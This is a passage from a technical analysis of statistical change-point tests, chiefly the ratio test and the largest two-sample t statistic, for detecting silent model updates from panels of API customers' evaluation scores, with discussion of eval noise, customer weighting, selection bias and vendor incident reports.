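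That can't be the whole explanation, because step 4 did not restore the power in the simulations. With a third of the customers shifting in ten runs, the power was 6% for 50 customers and 5% for 200. Step 4 should remove the part of the shift that customers share and leave only the differences between their shifts. The critical value would then stay bounded while R grew with the number of customers, so the power should have recovered.

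Adding more API customers does not lower the threshold, because D(t) sums squared deviations customer by customer and the noise does not average out. A customer with 100 equally hard items and a pass rate of 80% has a σ of 4 percentage points. If every customer's score falls by the same amount halfway through ten runs, the fall must exceed 6.7 points for the change-time estimate to detect it reliably. A fall of 3 points would be obvious in the average of 200 such customers, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, but the change-time estimate would tend to indicate no change.

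When the change point is estimated correctly, the bootstrap can have more power than a test that uses critical values simulated from the limit distribution. The residuals then sum to zero separately before and after the change, which keeps the running sums in the bootstrap samples small and lowers the critical value.

### The insurance claims

The two ways of handling the correlation gave very different critical values for the American data on commercial car and truck insurance from 1988 to 1997. The 5% critical value for R was 52.4 from the simulated limit and 203.1 from the bootstrap. R was 39.9, below both. Peštová and Pešta suggest that ten years may be too few to estimate the correlation well, or that the data violate the model's assumptions.

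Both are possible. For example, companies of very different sizes do not share one σ, and a few large ones can dominate the artificial totals. A missed change would also raise the bootstrap value. The change-time estimate was 10, meaning no change, but this is weak evidence because the estimate detects only large shifts.

The result also depends on the statistic and the scale. Peštová and Pešta found no change with R, whether they used raw claims, log claims or claims divided by premiums. Maciak and colleagues found a change in the premium-adjusted claims with the sum-of-squares statistic S. When they took logarithms of these, they found a change with both S and R. Nobody knows whether claims really shifted in a common year, so we cannot tell from this application which result was right.

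### A steadier normaliser for short panels

*Changepoint in dependent and non-stationary panels* carries over to panels the statistic that divides the CUSUM of the whole series by the sum of the early and late ones. With C_t for the absolute value of the summed series' CUSUM at run t, it is

Q_N(T) = max over t = 1, …, T − 1 of C_t / (A_t + B_t).

A second version uses squares and adds the quotients over all t instead of taking the largest.

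Because the denominator of Q includes both stretches, a chance near-tie between the last two readings affects Q less than R. In the example with eight weekly averages, final averages of 78.0, 78.18 and 77.4 gave R values of 26.7, 267 and 6.7, and Q values of 13, 9.8 and 6.0.

The theory for Q keeps T fixed, so it suits short panels. It also allows the noise level to vary over time and customers to depend on one another. But the covariances within and between customers do not cancel (Maciak, 2022, *Estimation and Detection of Model Instabilities using Regularization and Self-normalization*). The remedy is again a bootstrap, this time with blocks of neighbouring rows. It uses a new change-time estimate based on how much readings before a candidate time differ from those after it.

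The user still has to choose the block size, although Maciak describes the method as fully data-driven. Blocks also make sense only if the customers that depend on each other are close together in the list. API customers have no natural order, and a disturbance on the provider's side could affect all of them at once.

### Normalisers that need long series

Some newer methods remove more unknowns, but only when there are many readings over time. Adding customers does not help, because they still produce only one total per run.

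Hong and colleagues use the range of the running sum, its maximum minus its minimum, as V. This avoids the loss of power that Shao and Zhang noticed for large shifts. A large shift keeps the running sum on one side of zero, so its range equals its peak and the statistic reaches its maximum of 1. The 5% critical value for long series is 0.91.

In a short series, the running sum often stays on one side of zero by chance, with probability 2/T for T independent readings. If the readings are arranged in a circle, exactly one of the T possible starting points gives a running sum that stays above zero until the end, and exactly one gives a sum that stays below. With eight readings, the statistic therefore equals 1 in a quarter of cases when nothing has changed. A 5% test of this kind needs at least 40 readings.

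Pešta and Wendler apply the same kind of statistic as Q to a single series whose noise level changes over time. They find critical values with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies each reading's deviation from the overall average by an independent standard normal number. This preserves the noise level at each time but destroys the correlation between readings. Losing the correlation matters in a short series but not in a long one, where correlation affects the statistic only through a scale factor that cancels. Their simulations used series of 100 to 400 readings. They also applied the method to Volkswagen's daily share price changes from January to November 2015 and dated a rise in volatility to 18 September, the day the American environmental regulator accused the company of cheating on emissions.

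Heinrichs and Mies (2026) also study a changing noise level in *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity*. They explain that ordinary self-normalisation fails here because the noise level no longer scales G and V by the same factor. When the noise is concentrated in one part of the series, the running sum behaves as if time passed quickly there and slowly elsewhere.

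The test compares how well straight-line pieces fit the running sum with and without additional jumps in the mean. Its critical values come from replacing the straight lines with curves that only rise or only fall. Speeding up or slowing down time does not change whether a curve rises or falls, so the same critical values are valid for any pattern of noise.

The guarantee holds only as the series becomes long. In a stress test with independent errors and almost all the noise near the end of the series, the false-alarm rate was 78% with 100 readings, 6% with 200 and zero with 500. The rate for Shao and Zhang's test stayed near 50% at all three lengths. At one reading a day, collecting 500 readings would take more than 16 months.

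## How much power the ratio test has in short panels

The ratio test doesn't require the auditor to estimate the noise variance, but it has much less power than an ordinary CUSUM test. With ten runs and 50 customers, it often fails to detect shifts that the ordinary test detects every time. Most of the loss comes from the ratio's denominator, which can depend on only two readings.

### The ratio test and the ordinary CUSUM in simulations

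Peštová and Pešta (2016) compared R with the ordinary CUSUM of the summed series. They simulated 5,000 data sets for each combination of run count (10 or 25), customer count (50 or 200) and one of several kinds of noise. The target false-alarm rate was 5%.

| Noise within each panel | Runs | False alarms, ratio test | False alarms, ordinary test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 10 | 4.9–5.2% | 6.6–7.5% |
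| Independent | 25 | 4.7–5.4% | 5.5–6.1% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring runs | 10 | 6.1–6.8% | 17.5–17.9% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring runs | 25 | 6.8–7.0% | 18.7–22.0% |

The ranges cover both customer counts and two noise distributions, one normal and one with heavier tails. With autocorrelated noise, the ordinary test raised more than three times as many false alarms as it should. Going from 50 to 200 customers made little difference at ten runs, and longer panels made the problem slightly worse.

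To measure power, Peštová and Pešta let the level change halfway through the series for a third, two thirds or all of the customers. The shifts varied evenly between 1 and 3, in units of the noise's standard deviation when the noise was independent and normal. The ordinary test detected the change in at least 99% of cases in every setting. With independent normal noise and ten runs, the ratio test detected it in 23.5% of cases when a third of 50 customers shifted, in 64.1% when all 50 did, and in 92.8% when all 200 did. (The bootstrap version usually did worse still.)

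The ordinary test's extra false alarms can't be the main reason for its higher power, although Peštová and Pešta attribute the difference to them. With independent normal noise, ten runs and 50 customers, the ordinary test had a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, less than two percentage points above the ratio test's, but it detected the change in 100% of cases, compared with 23.5% for the ratio test.

### Near-ties between the last two totals

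A short calculation, which Peštová and Pešta do not give, accounts for the low power. Assume that the readings are independent and normal, and divide the totals of the summed series by σ√N so that their noise has a standard deviation of 1. At the last permitted split, t = T − 2, the denominator B of the ratio is half the gap between the last two totals. This half-gap has a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and it is often close to zero. For small b,

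P(B < b) ≈ (2/√π) × b ≈ 1.13b.

The ratio at this split exceeds x when B is smaller than A/x, where A is the numerator, the largest CUSUM in the first T − 2 runs. A and B come from different runs and are therefore independent, so

P(R > x) ≈ 1.13 × E(A)/x

for large x, where E(A) is the average of A when nothing has changed. The other splits add little. With three readings in the late stretch, two running sums must both be close to zero to make the denominator small, and the probability of that falls like 1/x². With longer late stretches it falls faster still.

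For n independent readings, the average largest CUSUM is about 0.869√n − 0.583. The first term is the average for a path observed continuously, and the second corrects for observing it only at separate runs. *Tests for a Change-Point* (James, James and Siegmund, 1985), which studies changes in a single series, also uses the constant 0.583 in its approximations. The formula gives about 1.55 for the six readings in the early stretch when T = 8, and about 1.87 for the eight readings when T = 10. Setting the probability to 5% then gives critical values of about 35 for eight runs and 42 for ten.

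Because the statistic's tail falls like 1/x, reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% requires a critical value five times as large, about 210 instead of 42 for ten runs. For a normally distributed statistic, the critical value would only rise from 1.96 to 2.58. The heavy tail also makes the critical value hard to simulate. With the 2,000 artificial series that Peštová and Pešta used, the simulated 5% critical value has a standard error of about 10%, so an auditor could easily get 38 or 46 instead of 42. Reducing the standard error to 1% takes about 190,000 series.

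The same heavy tail explains why autocorrelation raised the ratio test's false-alarm rate so little. A correlation of 0.3 makes the ratio at a late split about 40% larger. If the auditor ignores the correlation, the false-alarm rate also rises by 40%, from 5% to 7%, whereas the same increase in a normally distributed statistic would raise it to 16%. The simulated tests allowed for the correlation, but their kernel reduced the estimated correlation between neighbouring runs to a quarter, so both tests had critical values that were too low. The ordinary test's false-alarm rate rose much more because its tail is thin.

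### Predicting the power

When the level shifts after run τ, the numerator at t = T − 2 is close to its noiseless peak,

K = Δ × τ(T − 2 − τ)/(T − 2),

where Δ is the standardised shift. The test detects the change if the half-gap is smaller than K/c, where c is the critical value. The power is therefore about

2Φ(√2 × K/c) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. For example, when all 50 customers shift by 2σ on average, Δ is 2 × √50, or 14.1. With ten runs and a change after the fifth, K is 14.1 × 5 × 3/8 = 26.5. Then √2 × 26.5/42.3 is 0.89, which gives a power of 62%. The formula comes close to the simulated results for independent normal noise throughout.

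| Customers | Share that shift | Δ | Predicted, T = 10 | Simulated, T = 10 | Predicted, T = 25 | Simulated, T = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 33% | 4.7 | 23% | 23.5% | 36% | 37.6% |
| 50 | 66% | 9.3 | 44% | 45.0% | 65% | 68.8% |
| 200 | 33% | 9.3 | 44% | 45.3% | 65% | 68.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 14.1 | 62% | 64.1% | 84% | 87.3% |
| 200 | 66% | 18.7 | 76% | 77.4% | 94% | 95.1% |
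| 200 | 100% | 28.3 | 92% | 92.8% | over 99% | 99.7% |

The test has nearly the same simulated power when two thirds of 50 customers shift as when one third of 200 do, and Δ is the same in both cases. The number of customers affects power only through Δ, which doubles if the number of customers quadruples and the share that shifts stays the same.

Peštová and Pešta attribute a drop in power to heavier tails and to dependence between runs. When all 50 customers shifted in ten runs, the power fell from 64.1% with independent normal noise to 51.9% with independent noise from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. But this t distribution has a variance of 5/3, and they do not mention rescaling it. In the formula, the larger variance alone lowers Δ from 14.1 to 11.0 and the predicted power to 51%. With normal noise and a correlation of 0.3, the power was 66.7%, slightly higher than with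 independent noise, probably because the critical value was too low.

### A t statistic on the same totals

The eight weekly averages from the worked example fell by 1.95 points, more than ten times their noise, but their R of 26.7 is below the critical value of 35.

For R to exceed 35, the last two averages would have had to be within about 0.15 points of each other, but they were 0.2 points apart. By the power formula, the ratio test has about a 49% chance of detecting a drop of this size after the fourth of eight runs, even though the drop would be obvious to anyone looking at the table. Whether the test detects it depends on the difference between the last two averages.

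The sum-of-squares statistic S has the same weakness. For eight independent readings, a similar approximation puts its 5% critical value at about 2,400, and S was only 1,681 in the example. In the simulations of Maciak and colleagues, which included small disturbances common to all customers, S's detection rate was usually at most five percentage points higher than R's.

A two-sample t statistic also works without knowing σ. For a given split, it divides the difference between the average levels before and after by its estimated standard error:

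t = (difference in averages) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs on the two sides, and s² is the sum of the squared deviations of the readings from their own side's average, divided by T − 2. σ cancels, as it does in R. In the example, s is 0.158, so the standard error is 0.158 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.112 and t is 1.95/0.112, or about 17.

The auditor doesn't know the right split and has to take the largest t over all seven, which requires a higher critical value than a single split would. Dividing the 5% equally among the seven splits gives a critical value of about 4.0, which is slightly stricter than necessary. *On the Likelihood Ratio Test for a Shift in Location* (1979) deals with the exact distribution of this largest value, under an equivalent definition. The t of 17 in the example is far above 4.0, so a test can easily detect the drop even when the variance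 is unknown.

The difference comes from how many readings contribute to the denominator. The t statistic uses the variation on both sides of the split, as does the self-normaliser of Shao and Zhang that *Ordinal Patterns Based Change Points Detection* (2025) adopts. For eight runs, s has six degrees of freedom, so it combines six independent pieces of information about the noise, while the denominator of R at its last split has only one. Six pieces are rarely all close to zero at once, so the t statistic has a much thinner tail than R.

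The following table separates the sources of lost power for ten runs with a change after the fifth. It gives the standardised shift Δ that each test needs to reach 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The figures are approximate and assume independent normal readings.

| Test | Δ needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| Known variance, known split | 1.8 |
| Unknown variance, known split (t statistic) | 2.0 |
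| Known variance, search over all splits | 2.3 |
| Unknown variance, search over all splits (largest t) | 3.0 |
| Ratio statistic R, late stretch of at least three runs | 8 |
| Ratio statistic R as defined | 20 |

Not knowing the variance or the split raises the required shift from 1.8 to 3.0, and using R raises it to 20. A larger share of customers or a larger number of customers could make up for this, but offsetting the increase from 3 to 20 by adding customers alone would take more than 40 times as many. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the required Δ is about 4 for the largest t and about 100 for R.

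### Longer late stretches

The second-last row of the table leaves out the split at T − 2. With at least three readings in the late stretch, the tail falls like 1/x² and the 5% critical value for ten runs drops from 42 to about 9. In the worked example, the largest ratio would then be 11.4, at t = 5, against a critical value of about 7 for eight runs, so the test would detect the drop. However, the auditor must wait for a fourth reading after a silent update, and the test becomes more sensitive to autocorrelation. A 40% increase in the ratio would now double the false-alarm rate instead of raising it from 5% to 7%.

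In a long series, the auditor can leave out many splits and lose much less power than in a short one. *Ratio tests for change point detection* reports simulations with 200 readings and at least 40 on each side of every split. When the series had slight autocorrelation and shifted halfway through by half the noise's standard deviation, the ratio test detected the shift in 46.7% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. An ordinary CUSUM with the correct noise scale would detect it in roughly 80% of cases. The ratio test detected a shift twice as large in 91.9% of cases.

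Other variance-free tests can even have more power than an ordinary CUSUM, because the ordinary test relies on an imperfect estimate of the noise. Pešta and Wendler simulated series of 200 readings with a shift of 0.5 halfway through. Their two self-normalised statistics had more power than a CUSUM scaled with the Bartlett estimate, a common way to allow for autocorrelation. The CUSUM also raised too many false alarms. James and colleagues found that not knowing the variance makes little difference to false-alarm rates except in very small samples or at very low rates. For one CUSUM threshold with 40 readings, their approximations gave a false-alarm rate of 2.37% with an estimated variance and 2.50% with a known one.

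### What the t statistic requires

The critical values for t above assume independent readings. If neighbouring runs have a correlation of 0.3, the difference between the averages varies more and s tends to be too small. For ten runs split in the middle, t is typically about a third larger than it should be. Because t has a thin tail, this produces many more false alarms than it would for R. Climate researchers have the same problem when they look for sudden shifts in temperature records, and *Accounting for autocorrelation in detecting mean-shifts in climate data series* (Wang, 2008) proposes an empirical correction for a related test based on the largest t.

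With many customers, the auditor could instead estimate the correlation from the residuals and simulate the critical value of the largest t, as for R. The limit theorem for R also applies to t, since t too depends only on the summed series and σ cancels. Underestimating the correlation would be a bigger problem for t than for R, but a large shift can still be detected with a stricter critical value. In the example, t is 17, which would exceed the critical value even if it were 6 instead of 4.

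An auditor could also estimate σ from the individual customers' scores and use the ordinary CUSUM. Peštová and Pešta acknowledge that there are enough panels for this. But calculating the noise in the total from one customer's σ assumes that the customers are independent. The t statistic estimates the noise directly from the totals, so run-to-run disturbances that affect all customers also enlarge its denominator.

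### Early and late changes

In simulations, the ratio test had less power when the change came early. When all customers shifted after the third of ten runs, its power was 55.1% with 50 customers and 86.7% with 200. When they shifted after the fifth, power was 64.1% and 92.8%. With 25 runs and a change after the fifth, power was 62.9% and 92.7%. The ordinary test detected the change every time.

The power formula doesn't explain the drop at ten runs, because τ(T − 2 − τ) is 15 whether the change comes after the third run or the fifth. The simulated rates for the early change would fit a critical value of about 50 instead of 42. Peštová and Pešta suggest that the correlation estimate is less precise when one side of the change has few readings. A more specific explanation is that the change-time estimate misses the early change, as it does in the bootstrap, so a shift remains in the residuals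 and raises the simulated critical value.

Late changes are harder for R to detect, even when the auditor knows the correlation, because fewer readings from the new level can enter the numerator. The next table gives the Δ needed for 80% power with ten independent readings. A dash means that no shift is large enough.

| Change after run | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
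| R | 44 | 20 | 20 | 44 | – | – |
| R with numerator and denominator swapped | – | 44 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 44 |
| Largest t | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The auditor has to choose between R and the swapped statistic before looking at the scores. James and colleagues warn that people often apply change-point tests after noticing an apparent change, and that it is then inappropriate to choose a statistic based on where the change seems to be. An auditor who calculates both versions of R and keeps the larger needs a critical value of about 85 for ten runs. A change after run 3 or run 7 then requires a Δ of about 32 for 80% power.

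The largest t needs no such choice, and its power varies much less with the time of the change. An ordinary CUSUM has somewhat more power when the change is in the middle of a series and less when it is near the ends. James and colleagues compared the two for 40 readings with known variance, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for changes in one direction. For a change after reading 20, the CUSUM had a power of 63% and the largest two-sample statistic had 48%. For a change after reading 5, the CUSUM had 14% and the largest two-sample statistic had 19%.

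## Whether customers' evaluation scores fit the model

Suppose that 100 customers each run their own 200 pass/fail items through one endpoint every week for ten weeks. The model passes 80% of the items, and a silent update arrives after the fifth run. If all items are equally hard, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.83 percentage points. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.283 points, so a one-point drop for every customer gives a standardised shift Δ of about 3.5. No published work gives figures for this setting, and I calculated these from the binomial formula and the earlier approximations for power.

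The ratio test would detect the one-point drop in about 18% of cases. A test that knew both the variance and the date of the update would detect it almost every time, and the largest t, which knows neither, in more than 80% of cases. For 80% power, the ratio test needs a drop of about 5.8 points, or about 3,300 customers who each lose one point. (A single customer who knew the date would need about 126 runs before the update and 126 after it to detect a one-point drop with 80% power.)

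These figures assume that each customer's average is stable until the update, that the noise stays the same size, and that successive runs are independent.

### Rerunning the same items

The binomial formula overstates the noise when a customer reruns a fixed set of items of varying difficulty. An item that the model passes 99% of the time hardly ever changes its result, and neither does one that it passes 1% of the time. If item i has pass probability p_i and the answers are independent, the variance of the score between runs is

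(1/n) × average of p_i(1 − p_i) = (1/n) × [p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of the p_i],

where n is the number of items and p̄ is the average pass probability. The binomial formula leaves out the last term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two thirds of the binomial variance then comes from the randomness of the answers and one third from the choice of questions, which does not vary if the questions stay the same.

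Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄ describes the pass probabilities in many benchmarks well. This distribution puts most pass probabilities near 0 or 1 and halves the variance of each score. In the running example, each score would then have a standard deviation of 2.0 points instead of 2.83, and Δ would be 5.0. The ratio test would still detect the one-point drop only about 25% of the time.

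Agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, show the same effect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the 500 software problems of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 63.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, whereas the binomial formula gives 2.15. The agent had a 49.1% chance of solving a problem five times out of five and a 76.2% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so it solved most problems either almost always or almost never. A beta distribution that fits these two figures predicts a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, close to the observed 1.1.

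*AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar split from five identical runs of a coding agent. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

### What "variance unknown" means for an API customer

An API customer can estimate how much its scores vary by chance by asking the same questions again, whereas an insurer can't rerun 1993 to do the same for its claims. The panel already contains these repetitions because every run uses the same items, so the auditor can measure the noise without paying for extra queries.

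The simplest way to estimate a score's standard deviation is to count how many items change from pass to fail or back between one run and the next. An item with pass probability p changes with probability 2p(1 − p). If 16% of items change, the average of p(1 − p) is 8%, and a score on 200 items has a standard deviation of √(0.08/200), or 2.0 percentage points. In a series of ten runs, an update in the middle affects only one of the nine comparisons between neighbouring runs.

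Counting item by item is also more precise than calculating the standard deviation of a few total scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

If answers are independent, the binomial formula gives an upper limit on the variance of a customer's score, even when the customer shares only totals. Suppose the auditor uses a standard deviation of 2.83 points when the true figure is 2.0. A test at a known date with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% then has an actual rate of about 0.6%, and it still detects the one-point drop almost every time. A test that doesn't require the variance is therefore much less useful here than in insurance.

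The item-level estimate misses disturbances that affect a customer's whole run, such as a test machine that runs short of memory. The auditor can look for these by comparing how much the customers' scores vary between runs with how much the item-level estimate predicts they should. One customer's ten scores are too few for this comparison, but the scores from 100 customers together are enough.

### Agent tasks, clustered items and model judges

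Whole-run disturbances are a particular risk for agents, because their scores also depend on the machines that run the tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that removing strict limits on computing resources raised one Claude model's score by 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added 1.54 points. A customer who moves to larger machines halfway through the panel could cause a bigger shift than the silent update in the running example. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this.

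Long agent tasks can also produce scores far from normally distributed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found large differences between identical runs, including one run that scored zero. The differences were largest for tasks involving several applications, where an early mistake can ruin all the later steps. The variance of such scores is hard to calculate in advance.

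Clustered items, such as several questions about one passage of text, are a problem only for customers who draw new passages each week, perhaps from recent traffic. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP. That error includes the variation from drawing easy or hard passages. If a customer keeps the same passages, this variation cancels when the test subtracts the customer's average. If new passages tripled every customer's standard deviation, Δ in the running example would fall from 3.5 to 1.2.

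The same distinction applies to judges, which are models that grade another model's answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, decomposed the uncertainty in an average safety score from three judges. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between judges about particular items for another 16.7%, and randomness between repeated gradings for less than 0.5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise found that most of its measurement noise came from the tested model and not from the judge. If a customer always uses the same judge, that judge's leniency or strictness is present in every score, so it does no harm. A change in the judge itself is harmful, however, and more so if many customers share that judge.

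A test that doesn't require knowing the variance is useful for agent tasks and freshly drawn items. But this is a weak argument for the ratio test in particular, since the largest t statistic doesn't require knowing it either and has much more power.

### Stable averages and independent runs

The model assumes that a customer's average changes at most once. Chauvin and colleagues found about 0.8 suspected changes per endpoint per year at the provider Chutes and 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes occur at random, the chance of two or more in ten weeks is about 1% at the lower rate and 7% at the higher one. Their method also detects changes too small to affect a score, so short panels should rarely contain two changes that matter.

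Averages could also drift or follow a cycle while the model stays the same. *GardenBench* found no steady rise or fall for any of its models between 17 and 31 August 2026. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no drift either, but attributed about 20% of the variance to daily and weekly cycles, possibly caused by server load.

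The evidence for the cycles is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff tested about 88 frequencies separately, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four would appear significant by chance, and they found six. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.0068. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.0069, so a cycle could explain almost none of it. A customer can avoid the problem anyway by testing at the same hour on the same weekday, so that any daily or weekly cycle affects every run equally.

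If the average is stable and the model samples each answer afresh, successive scores are independent. Items that are hard every week lower the customer's average but do not create autocorrelation. The auditor could then use critical values for independent readings and avoid estimating the correlation, which causes problems in short panels. Slow changes on the customer's side, such as a test machine that stays overloaded for several weeks, would introduce autocorrelation.

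Customers' scores need not all have the same autocorrelation, although the theorems assume it. The autocorrelation of the summed scores is an average across customers, with more weight on noisier ones. The test remains valid for large groups if its critical value comes from this average.

The assumption of constant noise holds if nothing changes, but an update that shifts the pass rate violates it slightly, because the noise in pass/fail scores depends on that rate. When scores fall from 80% to 74.2%, the standard deviation rises by 9%. The denominator of the ratio statistic grows with it, so the test would detect the 5.8-point drop with a power of about 76% instead of 80%.

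### Customers of unequal size

Customers with few items have noisy scores. Suppose that ten of the 100 customers have only 10 items each instead of 200. Each of their scores then has a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and these ten customers contribute 69% of the variance of the total. For a one-point drop, Δ falls from 3.5 to 2.1. The auditor would do better to leave these customers out, which raises Δ to 3.4.

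A weighted sum keeps every customer in the analysis. If each customer's score is weighted by its number of items, Δ is also 3.4. This amounts to pooling all the items into one large test. The weights must stay the same in every run, because changing them would shift the total even if no score changed.

The theory covers weighted scores because Maciak and colleagues allow each customer a different noise scale, and weighting only changes that scale. They note that it is enough to know the ratios between the noise scales, which can be calculated from the item counts if the items are similar. Dividing insurance claims by premiums served a similar purpose.

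Weighting by measured precision can go wrong when some customers' tests are too easy. If an update lowers the log-odds of passing by the same amount on every item, and takes one point off a score of 80%, it takes only 0.12 points off a score of 98%. For 200 equally hard items, the noise also falls from 2.83 points at 80% to 0.99 at 98%, so weighting by one over the variance would give the easy test eight times as much influence. With 50 customers at each level, this would reduce Δ from 2.6 to 1.7. For this kind of update, the best weights are proportional to the number of items, whatever the difficulty.

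Estimated variances are also unreliable for small evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars fail when an evaluation has few items. A model with a true pass rate of 90% passes all of 20 independent items 12% of the time. When that happens, the binomial formula gives a variance of zero, so the weight is infinite.

Items that the model always passes or always fails add cost but no information about small changes. Tschisgale and Wulff chose their physics question after pilot tests showed that the model solved it only some of the time. Customers could select items the same way, as long as they do it before the panel starts. If they pick items because the model did well on them in the first run, scores will tend to fall in the second run even without an update.

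### Missing runs and edited tests

Customers must decide how to count requests that fail. *GardenBench* treats an answer that takes more than five minutes as wrong, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit 8% of the time. Under such a rule, a slower server lowers the score even if the answers stay the same. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) instead excluded failed runs when it compared GPT-4.1's results on one task across five days. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday.

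Leaving out failures changes what the score measures. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 300 of the 500 problems scores 60%, but it would score 62.9% if the evaluation left out 23 problems that it fails.

An auditor can avoid such jumps by comparing only items that have a result in every run and by recording timeouts separately. If an outage affects everyone, dropping that run for all customers is simpler.

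Editing a test causes a similar jump. If a customer replaces 40 of 200 items that the model passes 80% of the time with harder ones that it passes 40% of the time, the score falls by 8 points. In a group of 100 customers, this moves the average by only 0.08 points, but edits by several customers in the same week could add up. Customers can keep running the old items alongside the new ones until the panel ends. They also need an exact record of which items each score includes. *GardenBench*, for example, reports 105 tests in one place and 102 in another, and its table of test suites adds up to 107.

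### Customers who join because they suspect a change

The most serious distortion may come from how customers enter the panel. Customers are more likely to share their scores if those scores have recently fallen, and some scores fall by chance.

Suppose 1,000 customers each have ten scores and nothing has changed. Each customer compares the average of the last five scores with that of the first five, and the 100 with the largest drops send their data to an auditor. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 1.79 points, so the worst tenth show an average drop of about 3.1 points. Among these 100, Δ appears to be 11. The ratio test would raise a false alarm about half the time instead of 5% of the time, and the largest t would almost always raise one. More customers would make this worse, because the apparent drop stays the same size while the noise in the average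 shrinks.

Weighting or a better variance estimate can't correct this, because the scores are genuine. The auditor has to enrol customers before anyone suspects an update, or draw them at random from all customers who keep records. Customers who join later can contribute scores from then on, but those scores can't confirm an earlier update. The auditor should also keep the records of customers who leave, since those whose scores fell most may be the first to switch to another model.

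## Whether the change reaches all customers at the same time

The panel model has a single change time, τ, for all customers. Joseph and Wolfson introduced two models in 1992, as Dürre and Fried (2016) explain in *Robust change-point detection in panel data*. In the common change-point model, every series changes at the same time. In the random change-point model, each series has its own change time, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Most later work, including the ratio test, uses the common model.

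An update counts as reaching all API customers at the same time if it reaches them between the same two consecutive test runs. If everyone tests every Monday morning, an update that spreads from Tuesday to Friday has a common change time, but one that takes three weeks to roll out does not.

### One endpoint, one swap

In the simplest case, a provider replaces the single set of weights behind an endpoint. Every later request goes to the new model, so the change reaches all customers at the same time. Google's redirection of gemini-3.7-flash on 8 October 2026 should have worked this way, because it applied to the model name.

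A withdrawal can also reach all customers at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, effective immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The models returned more gradually. Fable 5 came back to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, while customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited longer. It returned with a new safety classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor pooling coding scores across platforms would therefore have seen any resulting drop in stages.

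Timing can also depend on how customers pay. Anthropic gave API customers full access to Fable 5 when it launched on 9 June, but planned to bring the model to subscription plans in stages. This supports assuming a common change time among API customers, although a launch is not a silent update.

### What went wrong at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence on unannounced changes comes from two accounts that Anthropic published after users complained. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes a month of complaints to three separate changes.

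| Change | Start | End | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System-prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected the coding tool Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but Anthropic does not say which of them each change affected. It says that the API "was not impacted", so customers who tested the models directly through the API should have seen no difference. The lower reasoning effort was not fully silent, because a dialog in the product explained it.

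A customer who tested Claude Code every Friday would have had five readings with the lower reasoning effort and one with the new instruction. The deletion bug overlapped with the last two of those five, but would have affected them only if the tests left sessions idle. A customer who tested on Tuesdays would have missed the new instruction, which was in place only from a Thursday to the following Monday.

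Anthropic explains that the changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, but a wider set later showed that the new instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company has promised to roll out changes gradually when they might reduce the model's intelligence. Gradual rollouts should catch mistakes earlier, but they also make it less likely that a change reaches all customers at the same time.

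The earlier incident did affect the API. Anthropic's September 2025 *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve its models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

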